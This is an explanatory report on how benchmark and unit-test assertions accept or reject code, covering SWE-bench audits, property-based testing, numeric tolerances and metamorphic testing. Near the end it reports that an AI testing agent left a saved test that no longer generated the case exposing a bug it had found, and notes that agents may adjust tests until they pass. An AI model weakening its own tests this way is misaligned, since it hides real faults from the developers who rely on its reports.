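The issue never mentions the function's name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, or adds it to an existing function, the import fails and Python stops before it runs any assertions, so loosening them would not help. The task passed both Jimenez and colleagues' filter for such names and OpenAI's review for Verified.

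Another problem, in the task sympy-18199, is that the tests check more than the agent is asked to fix. The agent sees only an issue about SymPy's `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*), meaning that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed that and two other reported problems, and it added support for moduli that aren't prime. The tests cover all of these changes, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the rest.

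The expected values in such a test can be correct. The solutions of a modular equation are determined by arithmetic, so an exact comparison suits them. The test is unfair because the agent could not have known that it should change how the function handles those inputs. Loosening the assertion would be the wrong fix because it would weaken a good check of behaviour that somebody wanted. The benchmark's maintainers could instead describe the extra work in the task or leave those tests out of the grade.

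It isn't always clear whether a test has caught a faulty patch or rejected a correct one. The issue in django-13794 is that a template filter, a small function that formats values on a web page, can't join ordinary text to text that Django computes only when needed. One benchmark test requires the `+` operator to work on two numbers that are also computed only when needed. Aggarwal and Hu note that a repair inside the filter passes the filter's own tests but fails this one. A programmer who thought the cause was in how Django handles these delayed values might fix both the text and the number cases. The test therefore accepts only one of two approaches that the issue permits.

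### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that models kept failing

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

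OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had various other problems. The 35.5% covers more than over-exact assertions, since it also includes pylint-4551, whose tests require a function name that the description doesn't state.

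The 59.4% figure also can't be used to estimate how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks have such flaws. A test that rejects correct patches makes its task hard to solve, so tasks with strict tests are bound to be overrepresented among those that a capable model keeps failing. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* makes the same objection and treats the audit as evidence of how grading goes wrong, not how often it does across the benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of 138 tasks, so at least about 16.4% of all 500 are flawed. It would mostly have missed tests that accept wrong patches, since o3 would tend to pass those tasks.

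OpenAI also noticed that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A test this strict can therefore fail an agent that solves the stated problem without remembering the project's history.

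### Estimates for whole benchmarks

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the company's next audit, which started with all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process labelled 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

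These percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark, so they are closer to a true rate than the February figure. They probably still miss some flaws, because neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The two groups also differed over tests that check too little of the requested feature. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the pipeline's for 4.1%. The true share may be higher than either figure, because the filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, which help identify tests that reject correct patches but are little help in finding tests that accept wrong ones. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, since OpenAI published the overall finding without the labels for individual tasks, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) complains.

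Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure strictness alone, on both benchmarks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked them to rate from 1 to 4 whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A score of 3 means the tests require one valid choice among several, such as a particular message, order or value. A score of 4 means the tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, for example on a private function or an unstated name. A task counted as overspecified only if both models gave it at least a 3.

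Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks that earlier human reviews had classified. The pair of models flagged 89% of the tasks known to have strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. The 4% may understate the false alarm rate for other tasks, because at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved each "fine" task and all three of OpenAI's original annotators had approved it. Tasks of medium difficulty could well produce more false alarms.

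| Benchmark | Tasks | Flagged | Final score of 3 | Final score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 117 (23%) | 78 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 258 (35%) | 143 | 115 |

A score of 3 is the closest measure in these studies to a count of over-exact assertions, and two thirds of the flagged tasks in Verified received it. The share of tasks flagged depends heavily on the sample. The models flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of those agents had solved.

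Hard tasks might be flagged for reasons other than strict tests, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and then regraded old patches. Of 2,186 patches that had originally failed, 61% now passed. If all of those deserved to pass, each of the top 30 agents would pass 33 to 60 more tasks, raising its score by up to 12 percentage points. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by even more.

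The 61% overestimates the share of patches that were wrongly rejected, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks that neither model had flagged. Claude left all of those tests unchanged when given the choice, but when they forced it to loosen the tests, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that strict tests had rejected many correct patches, but it doesn't identify which ones.

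### How SWE-Bench Pro's authors responded

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, published a revised version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, discarded 89 and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. The paper lists each changed task once, under its main defect. In 141 tasks, the tests enforced a requirement missing from the instructions, and in 34 the tests were insufficient. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading program or its environment that were unrelated to assertions.

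In one task from Vuls, a program that scans for security flaws, the instructions told agents to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removed the `.app` ending. The repair left the assertion unchanged and added a sentence to the instructions saying that the program should remove `.app`.

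The engineers always required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, without revealing how the patch implements it. They did not loosen a test to match its instructions. Most repairs of this type were short additions that gave an exact value, text, order or function signature. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the edited instructions and pass the hidden tests.

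In the terms of the previous section, this makes an assertion fair by shrinking *S*(*x*) until it matches *A*(*x*). The equality check stays just as strict, which avoids the trade-off in the loosened Astropy test. The drawback is that the task now contains part of its own answer. An agent that would have overlooked the `.app` ending is reminded of it, so the score no longer reflects whether the agent could have worked out that detail from the surrounding code. The engineers discarded a task if they could state a requirement only by describing how the reference patch worked.

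The engineers did much less about tests that accept incorrect patches. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, which stores data for reuse. A version that never saved or found any data passed. The engineers added one assertion to one task with this kind of problem and discarded the other 33, including the Flipt task, without writing any new tests.

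## What do property checks catch, and what do they let through?

When a specification leaves part of a result open, a tester can check one feature of the result and ignore the rest. Suppose that `load_profile(7)` should return a dictionary describing user 7, and that the programmer may choose most of its contents:

```python
profile = load_profile(7)
assert "email" in profile
```

If every profile must have an email address, this property check accepts every correct profile, whatever other keys it has. It also accepts a profile with user 8's email address.

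The word "property" is also used in *property-based testing*, where a program generates many inputs and the test makes the same assertion about each result. A property check on one result is looser than an exact-value check and tests no additional inputs. A property-based test may be just as loose on each input, but it can test inputs the tester would not have thought of.

### One assertion, many inputs

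The technique comes from QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis, the most popular equivalent for Python, dates from 2015, as its creator recounts in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019). Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define a property-based test as an approximate check of a claim of this form:

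∀*x* ∈ *X*: pre(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *f* is the program, *X* is the set of all inputs, and *Q* is the property. The precondition pre(*x*) is true if the program is supposed to handle *x*. Since *X* is usually too large to try in full, a generator samples from it, drawing 100 inputs by default in Hypothesis. If an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller one that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

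Extra inputs help only if some of them produce a result that the assertion rejects. Let *p* be the share of generated inputs that do. If the draws are independent, which is only roughly true of Hypothesis, the chance that *n* inputs all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 37% with 100 inputs and 3% with 350.

If *p* is zero, the check will miss the bug however many inputs are tried. For example, the repaired counting check for the median accepts the upper middle value of any even-length list, so code with the original bug would pass on every list Hypothesis could generate.

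A property-based test can also assert an exact result. One of the tests in Naziri and colleagues' study generates three strings, passes them to a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB, and requires the result to equal the output of Python's `str.replace`.

### Sorting

Sorting shows how two loose properties can combine into an exact one. This test generates lists of integers:

```python
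@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The first assertion requires the output to be in ascending order. `Counter` counts how often each value occurs, so the second requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

Alone, the first assertion would accept a function that always returns an empty list, and the second would accept one that returns its input unchanged. Together they allow only one output for a list of integers, which is the same integers in ascending order, with each value appearing as often as it did in the input. The two assertions are therefore as strict as comparing `ys` with the correct list, but the tester doesn't have to write that list.

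*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents write property-based tests, gives an example of a faulty quicksort. The function picks one element, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and drops any others equal to the one it picked, so it turns `[0, 0]` into `[0]`. The output is still in order, so only the check that it is a permutation of the input catches the fault. An exact-value check on `[5, 3, 4]` would miss it because that list has no repeated values.

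The two properties do not determine the sequence of items with equal sort keys. If a program sorts orders by date, two orders from the same day may appear either way round. A *stable* sort keeps them in their original sequence, but an unstable one also passes this test. If the specification requires stability, the tester can pair each value with its original position, sort the pairs by value alone, and check that the positions ascend wherever values are equal.

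The test also doesn't check what happens to the caller's list, and that omission can defeat both assertions:

```python
def my_sort(xs):
    xs.clear()
    return xs
```

This function deletes all the data and passes. The test reads `xs` after the call, when both lists are empty, so they are in order and have the same elements. Copying the input before the call and comparing the output with the copy would catch the deletion. Also asserting that `xs` still equals the copy would rule out any change to the caller's list.

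### Sanity checks

A sanity check such as `assert r is not None` is the loosest kind of property check. If the call that produces `r` raises an exception, the test already fails, so the assertion matters only when the call finishes. A Python function that ends without reaching a `return` statement returns `None`, so the check catches a patch that omits the return value in one branch. But if the test's next line reads `r.name`, a `None` result would usually crash there anyway, and the assertion adds only a clearer error message.

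A type check can add more, because a value of the wrong type may go unnoticed for some time before anything crashes, as the raw lists could in the paginator example. It is the right check when the error is in the type.

A check for a missing value would also have caught the fault that the ArangoDB test found. When the text to search was empty, the function returned `null` instead of an empty string. But the check would have needed that input, and most faults are less obvious. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported from their property-based tests, only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results. A few of those might fail a sanity check, as the `null` would have, but a test that only checked for crashes would miss all of them.

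Sometimes the most practical check is that the code doesn't crash. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) suggests this check for libraries with one or two entry points, such as parsers. A generator can produce thousands of valid documents, but predicting the right output for each one would take a second parser. The check is less suitable when the specification says what the output should contain. In one of Jing and colleagues' tasks, a model's test asserted only that some return statement existed, so it missed a bug in what that statement looked like.

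### Property tests and unit tests in 40 projects

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, compared the two styles of test as developers really use them. They took the test suites of 40 Python projects that use Hypothesis and measured how many mutants each style of test found. Canedo, who uses the study as a baseline, gives the totals. The tests detected 1,610 mutants, of which unit tests found 1,365 and property tests found 467. Those counts imply this split:

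| Found by | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 1,143 | 71% |
| Property tests only | 245 | 15% |
| Both | 222 | 14% |

Canedo puts the share of mutants found by both unit tests and property tests at about 15%, slightly above what the counts imply. Unit tests found more mutants in 32 of the projects, property tests found more in six, and the two tied in two.

Yet Ravi and Coblenz also found that the average property test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Both results can hold because the projects had many more unit tests. If the 50-fold ratio applied to the pooled totals, there would be nearly 150 unit tests for every property test. This is only a rough illustration because the ratio is an average and several tests can detect the same mutant.

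The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Canedo's air traffic control simulator. In a module that calculates angles, the hand-written tests killed 48 of 50 mutants and the property tests killed 40. There were 1,708 hand-written tests, many of which touched the module only incidentally, so they averaged 0.03 kills each, compared with 0.93 for the property tests.

Despite the 50-fold figure, a project that replaced fifty unit tests with one property test could miss faults, because unit tests alone found 1,143 of the mutants. Developers may also choose property tests for the functions that suit them best, which would bias the comparison. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference remains after controlling for how much code the tests run, but that adjustment wouldn't remove that bias.

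Property tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection contained something were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. These assertions are among the loosest a tester can write, which suggests that a test shouldn't be judged by its assertion alone. They may have done well partly because a mutant that crashes the program fails the test whatever the assertion is, and a test with many inputs has many chances to trigger a crash.

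Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of generated inputs. Within the first 20 inputs, the property tests found 76% of the mutants they would eventually find, and Canedo gives a figure of 96% within 350. These percentages don't show how many mutants remained undetected, but they suggest that after a few hundred inputs a tester will usually gain more by changing the generator or the property than by running the test for longer.

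A generator's choice of values can matter more than their number. After Canedo repaired one of the simulator's property tests, the test caught a mutant that changed `altitudeFt <= 14000` to `altitudeFt < 14000`. The two versions differ only at 14,000 feet, which no hand-written test had tried. The generator produced that altitude because it drew altitudes in whole thousands of feet.

### Property tests written by language models

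Language models can now do much of the work of writing these tests. Maaz and colleagues prompted the coding agent Claude Code to read a Python module, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests and investigate any failures. They ran it on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it produced 984 bug reports.

Some of the bugs violated simple properties. NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution should never return a negative value. The agent tested this and found that rounding errors sometimes made the results negative. NumPy's maintainers merged a fix. Another package had a function for splitting a dictionary into chunks, and the agent tested that the chunks could be put back together. The test failed because the function returned the first chunk every time.

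Many reports were false alarms. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Their initial judgements often differed, which suggests it can be hard to tell whether a broken property is a bug.

Naziri and colleagues ran a lightly adapted version of this agent, with the newer model Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included compilers and databases. They compared it with Proptest-AI, which asks a model for properties and tests but doesn't run them. Shukla and colleagues tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. They compared an agent that took its first properties from the requirements with one that saw only the code. The studies' false-alarm rates differ widely:

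| Study | What the reviewers judged | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 bug reports | 56% |
| Naziri and colleagues, adapted agent | 30 distinct test failures | 30% |
| Naziri and colleagues, Proptest-AI | 30 distinct test failures | 13% |
| Shukla and colleagues, requirements first | 204 failing tests | 95% |
| Shukla and colleagues, code only | 193 failing tests | 96% |

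Much of the difference probably comes from what was judged and who judged it. Maaz and colleagues sampled their 50 reports after a model had scored all 984 and the lowest-scoring fifth had been removed. Naziri and colleagues judged failures before any such filtering, and their samples are too small to show that one tool was better than the other. Shukla and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 both to write the tests and to review the results, so the review may have repeated some of the mistakes made in writing the tests. People checked only 25 of the bugs.

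Filtering can remove most false alarms before they reach a maintainer. In their main bug search, Naziri and colleagues had a model discard doubtful failures, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves before reporting it. Of the 180 reports, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and had not yet decided on 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

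The source of the properties affected which bugs Shukla and colleagues found. Their two agents found 169 distinct candidate bugs, of which 70 came from both, 56 only from the agent that began with the requirements, and 43 only from the agent that worked from the code alone. The bugs found only by the requirements agent were mostly wrong calculations and broken workflows, while nearly half of those found only by the code-only agent involved malformed or out-of-range input. A property taken from the code can repeat the code's mistake, which may be why the code-only agent missed some of the broken workflows.

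### Where generated inputs fall short

PBT-Bench can measure missed bugs as well as false alarms, because Jing and colleagues inserted all 365 bugs into the libraries. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed with the bug present and passed with the bug removed. When told to write property tests from the documentation, the models found 42% to 83% of the bugs.

Jing and colleagues also gave the models a more open-ended prompt, which led them to write ordinary tests with fixed inputs. The researchers used automatic rules to classify 160 failures under each prompt. With fixed inputs, 59% of the failures came from wrong assertions, usually because the model had made up an incorrect expected value. With property tests, that share fell to 21%, and more of the failures came from problems with the inputs.

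In 31% of the property-test failures, the model had told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that would have revealed the bug. One bug appeared only when two values were equal, and the test contained this line:

```python
assume(val1 != val2)
```

`assume` discards any input that doesn't meet its condition, so the test never tried two equal values. In another 31%, the generator's range was wrong. One test drew cache expiry times from all integers, so it was extremely unlikely to hit the exact second at which the bug appeared. Almost no cases matched the rules for a property that was itself too weak, though those rules covered only a few patterns of weak assertion.

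The generator also varies only what the test's author thought to vary. One of the two bugs that no model found reliably was in bidict, a library for dictionaries that can be searched in both directions. When `update()` was given another bidict, it replaced the dictionary's existing entries instead of adding to them. A test that made this call would trigger the bug on about 70% of generated inputs, but the models rarely wrote one.

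### Properties that are hard to state or wrong

*Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2027) describes property-based testing as shifting developers' effort from writing examples to stating invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. Finding a useful invariant can be difficult, and Shukla and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners called this the hardest part of the technique. A sorted list should be in order, but a function that calculates shipping costs with a dozen exceptions may have no equally simple rule. For that function, a few exact-value checks from cases worked out by hand may work better.

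Some properties are easy to state but hard to observe. The manual for cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it has read a given line. In Naziri and colleagues' study, the agent worked around this by using an unrelated fact, cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings, added the line in question, and checked whether cronie reported that there were too many.

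A property can also sound right and be wrong. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. It didn't for some years in the Julian calendar, but the maintainers explained that this was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems. In another case, the agent expected `LookupDict`, a class built on Python's dictionary type, to behave like a dictionary, although a maintainer had already said it wasn't meant to.

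Generating many inputs makes an overly strict property easier to notice, because correct code will probably fail it on some input. For example, random lists would soon expose the original counting check for the median, because some would have repeated values in the middle. Benchmark developers can look for such mistakes by running the property on the reference patch. This won't reveal a requirement that the reference patch happens to meet but other valid patches don't, such as pytest's 42-character limit. It also won't reveal a property loose enough to accept much incorrect code, because the reference patch passes that too.

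An agent mid-task has no reference patch to run its tests against. When a property fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and it may adjust the test until it passes, which can remove a real failure. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges the elements of an array, the agent in Naziri and colleagues' study found and reported a bug that appeared when there were no dimensions to rearrange. The final saved test no longer generated that case, so it would have passed despite the bug.

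## What do range, tolerance and relational checks catch?

A specification can limit a number without giving its exact value, and some correct programs return slightly different numbers on each run. In either case, a test can accept a set of values or compare two results with each other. Coding agents rarely write these checks, but numerical and machine-learning code is hard to test without them.

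| Check | Example | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | `assert 0 <= p <= 1` | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Inequality between results | `assert loss_after < loss_before` | Any fall in the loss, however small |
| Approximate equality | `assert abs(r - 2.5) <= 0.1` | Any number from 2.4 to 2.6 |
| Expected exception | `with pytest.raises(ValueError): f(x)` | Any run that raises a `ValueError`, whatever the cause |
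| Metamorphic relation | `assert f(-x) == -f(x)` | Any two results of which one is the negative of the other |

### Bounds and inequalities

A range check catches impossible values. Suppose a function should return the probability that an email is spam. The check `0 <= p <= 1` rejects a patch that returns 85 for 85%. It accepts a patch that returns the probability that the email is *not* spam, since that number also lies between 0 and 1. It also accepts a patch that returns a percentage when the true probability is 0.5%, because the patch then returns 0.5.

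The way a tester writes a bound can also affect whether it catches NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. In Python, `<`, `<=`, `>` and `>=` are always false when one side is NaN, so `assert 0 <= p <= 1` rejects NaN but `assert not p > 1` accepts it.

Training a model should reduce its loss, a measure of its error. A test that checks whether the loss fell catches a patch that adjusts the model in the wrong direction. A patch that trains only one of the model's layers will probably pass, because the loss still falls a little. The tester could require the loss to halve, but would first have to know how far it falls in a correct run.

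### How much error a tolerance lets through

Suppose a check accepts any value within *w* of the correct value *v*. A patch that returns *v* + *e* passes exactly when |*e*| ≤ *w*, so the check misses every error of size *w* or less, whatever caused it.

A savings account might be meant to pay 5% interest once a year, while a faulty patch pays a twelfth of that rate every month. On £1,000, the correct balance after one year is £1,050.00 and the patch gives £1,051.16, so a test with a tolerance of £2 passes. After ten years the balances are £1,628.89 and £1,647.01, and a test with the same tolerance fails. Choosing an input that enlarges the error can help as much as narrowing the tolerance.

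Numerical tests often scale the band to the expected value. `assert_allclose`, a standard test function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, passes if

|actual − desired| ≤ atol + rtol × |desired|.

Here `atol` is the absolute tolerance, which stays the same for every value, and `rtol` is the relative tolerance, which grows with the expected one. The defaults are 0 and 10⁻⁷. KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write code for graphics processors, sets both to 0.01 for low-precision numbers. These settings give very different widths:

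| Desired value | Width with the defaults | Width with both at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01001 |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10,000.01 |

When the expected value is zero, the default relative tolerance is also zero, so the check becomes an exact comparison. Python's `math.sin(math.pi)` returns about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ because π is stored with a small rounding error, so comparing it with 0 fails even though the sine function works properly. An absolute tolerance fixes this but can be larger than the values being checked. When the right answer is 0.001, KernelBench's setting accepts anything from about −0.009 to 0.011, including zero, numbers with the wrong sign and numbers eleven times the right answer. For large values the relative part dominates, so an error of 10,000 passes when the right answer is a million.

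### Why correct programs need some room

When correct programs add the same numbers in different orders, rounding usually makes their results differ only in the last digits, but the difference can be large if big numbers cancel. In Python, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` gives 0.0 and `(1e16 - 1e16) + 1` gives 1.0. A relative tolerance wide enough to accept both would be useless as a test.

Choosing a tolerance is a practical problem for GPU kernels, the small programs that do a machine-learning model's arithmetic on graphics processors. Correct kernels may add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so their rounding can differ. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that correct versions of one kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 0.125 on inputs with rows of values close to zero. A test that used 0.125 throughout would be 20 times looser than necessary on the ordinary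 inputs.

Shi instead calculates a separate band for each output number from the inputs and the roundings that a correct kernel may make. On one GPU, this method killed 116 of 124 mutants and rejected no correct kernel in 33,960 runs. Four sets of fixed tolerances each killed between 59 and 83. The tester has to describe where the kernel rounds, and a mistake in that description can cause false rejections.

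To check whether the fixed tolerances only needed better tuning, Shi tried 400 tuned settings on 53 mutants from one library. Settings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs killed no more than 31 mutants. Any setting that killed 50, as the calculated bands did, rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs.

Developers may respond to false rejections by widening the accepted range. Shi estimates that, in the histories of 11 kernel libraries, changes loosening a test's tolerance outnumbered changes tightening one by about 2.5 to 1. One current test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

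When a test with a wide tolerance misses a fault, the tolerance may not be the cause. In vLLM, a program for running language models, a kernel read from the wrong place in memory. Its test mostly used 0.5 for both tolerances, but it also compared only a small part of the output and left out one of the affected cases. When Shi reproduced the fault, a check using the test's own tolerance caught it in 75 of 80 runs, so the limited comparison and the missing case probably mattered more.

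Tolerances hide some kinds of fault much more often than others. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) put deliberate faults into kernels and found that KernelBench's official check missed 16.9% of them, including 78.6% of the precision faults but only 8.7% of the ordinary arithmetic ones. This fits the formula, because keeping a running total in a less precise number format usually causes a small error, while replacing a plus with a minus usually causes a large one.

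Some outputs may have no good tolerance. *MKEvolve* (2026) tested an attention block, a component of most language models. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, and 0.01 missed two of five bugs. Later steps in the block can reduce an error from an earlier one, so *MKEvolve* also checks each intermediate result with its own tolerance. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make code faster, instead increases the absolute tolerance in proportion to the square root of a sum's length. Its checks accepted at most 2.1% of deliberately corrupted outputs in one setting and 7.0% in another. These rates depend on how large the corruptions were, so they don't show that its tolerances are better than KernelBench's.

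Even a perfect tolerance would miss faults that the test inputs never trigger. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, re-examined 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had accepted. The usual check, with a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that their stricter tests rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter tests accepted. The most common failure was returning an ordinary number where the original code returned NaN or infinity, which typical random inputs would not reveal. Some of those kernels may not have been meant to support such inputs. Even with the test for this failure excluded, 42.9% of the kernels failed at least one of the other tests.

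### Setting bounds for random algorithms

Randomness in training and sampling is another source of variation in machine-learning tests. These tests often assert that a model's accuracy is above some bound. If the bound is too tight, the test becomes *flaky*, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

*FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) describes a test in pyPESTO, a library for fitting models to data, that draws 1,000 random samples and requires their distance from the true distribution to be below 0.1. The test failed in 17 of 500 runs of unchanged code. The paper's tool, also called FLEX, ran the test 100 times, fitted a curve to the largest distances and estimated that 99.9% of runs would stay below 0.2. The developers accepted 0.2 as the new bound.

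The new bound would usually miss a fault that typically raised the distance to 0.15, which the old bound would have caught on most runs. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that too high a bound may miss bugs, but they didn't measure how many.

FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests, with a new bound for 19 and automatic reruns for the other nine. Reruns also let faults through. If a fault makes a test fail 80% of the time, the test passes 20% of the time with one run, but 36% of the time if it is rerun once after a failure.

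FLEX also relies on the code being correct, because it sets the tolerance from that code's own results. In Hummingbird, a library that converts trained models, a test allowed a difference of about 0.00001, but FLEX calculated a tolerance of more than 3. The developers investigated and found a bug.

In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues measured how many faults tests miss because their bounds are too loose. They took 87 tests whose outputs varied from run to run but which had never failed on correct code, and looked for tighter bounds that would still let correct code pass at least 99% of the time. For 23 of the tests, a tighter bound raised the share of mutants killed by at least five percentage points. The average for those 23 rose from 36% to 52%. One of them had killed no mutants with its original bound.

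One example comes from CleverHans, a library for fooling image classifiers and other models with altered inputs. Its test requires the model to give its original answer on less than half of the altered inputs. In 100 runs of the correct code, that share never exceeded 0.24. A mutant with a plus in place of a minus weakened the attack, but the share stayed below 0.5, so the test passed. Lowering the bound to 0.29 increased the percentage of mutants killed from 77% to 88%. A bound of 0.18 would have killed 95%, but Xia and colleagues estimated that correct code would pass only 84% of the time.

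Even with the new bounds, nearly half the mutants survived on average. Xia and colleagues had counted only mutants that detectably changed the spread of results, so many of the survivors probably produced values that correct code can also produce, and no single bound can separate those mutants from correct code.

A 99% pass rate is also a bigger problem for a benchmark than for a developer, who can rerun a failed test. If a correct patch had to pass 50 such tests once each, and their failures were independent, the benchmark would reject it about 40% of the time.

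Some developers avoid the problem by fixing the *seed*, the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers. Every run of the same code then gives the same result, so the test can use a tight bound. But the test tries only one sequence of random numbers, and a correct patch that draws them in a different order may fail.

### Exceptions raised for the wrong reason

A function should read dates written like `2026-02-28` and raise a `ValueError` if the date doesn't exist. A tester might use 30 February:

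```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    parse_date("2026-02-30")
```

This patch passes:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d-%m-%Y").date()
```

The format string swaps the day and the year. Python raises a `ValueError` because the text doesn't match the format, before checking how many days February has. The patch would also reject every valid date.

`pytest.raises` accepts the named exception from any line inside the `with` block, including a line that only prepares the input. It also accepts subclasses of that exception. Python's error for malformed JSON is a subclass of `ValueError`, so a test that expects `ValueError` could pass because the function failed to read its settings file. If the first of two calls in the block raises the exception, the second never runs.

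The tester can make the check stricter by adding `match="day"`, which requires the error message to contain that word. This rejects the faulty patch, but it would also reject a correct one whose message was "no such date". A test with a valid date avoids depending on the wording:

```python
assert parse_date("2026-02-28") == date(2026, 2, 28)
```

The faulty patch fails this test because it raises an exception. Neither test is enough alone, since a patch that turned 30 February into 2 March could pass this one.

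### Relations between several runs

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the right answer even approximately. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new tests from ones that had already passed. For example, it is hard to check that a route across a large network is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest route back must be the same length. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues describe a *metamorphic relation* like this one as a way to change the input and a relation that the outputs must then satisfy.

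The second run can expose a fault even when the first answer is right. In another of the 1998 examples, a program solves three equations correctly, and substituting the solution back into them confirms it. If the tester swaps the second and third equations, which shouldn't affect the solution, the program reports that the equations have no solution.

The sine function shows what a relation can miss. For every *x*, sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), so a tester can check a sine function without knowing any of its values:

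```python
assert_allclose(my_sin(pi - x), my_sin(x), atol=1e-12)
```

The absolute tolerance is there because at *x* = 0 the expected value is zero and the default band would have no width. This wrong implementation satisfies the relation:

```python
def my_sin(x):
    return 4 * x * (pi - x) / pi**2
```

A parabola proportional to *x*(π − *x*) roughly follows the sine curve between 0 and π. Replacing *x* with π − *x* only swaps the two factors, so the result stays the same and the parabola passes a check that sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). Its values are wrong but satisfy the relation, just as the mean satisfies the negation check on the median.

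A second relation, sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), rules out the parabola. At *x* = π/6 it returns about 0.556, and at −π/6 it returns −0.778 instead of −0.556. Other wrong functions satisfy both relations, and one even gets through an added check that sin(π/2) = 1:

| Wrong function | sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) | sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) | sin(π/2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*x*(π − *x*)/π² | misses | catches | misses |
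| 2 sin(*x*) | misses | misses | catches |
| sin³(*x*) | misses | misses | misses |

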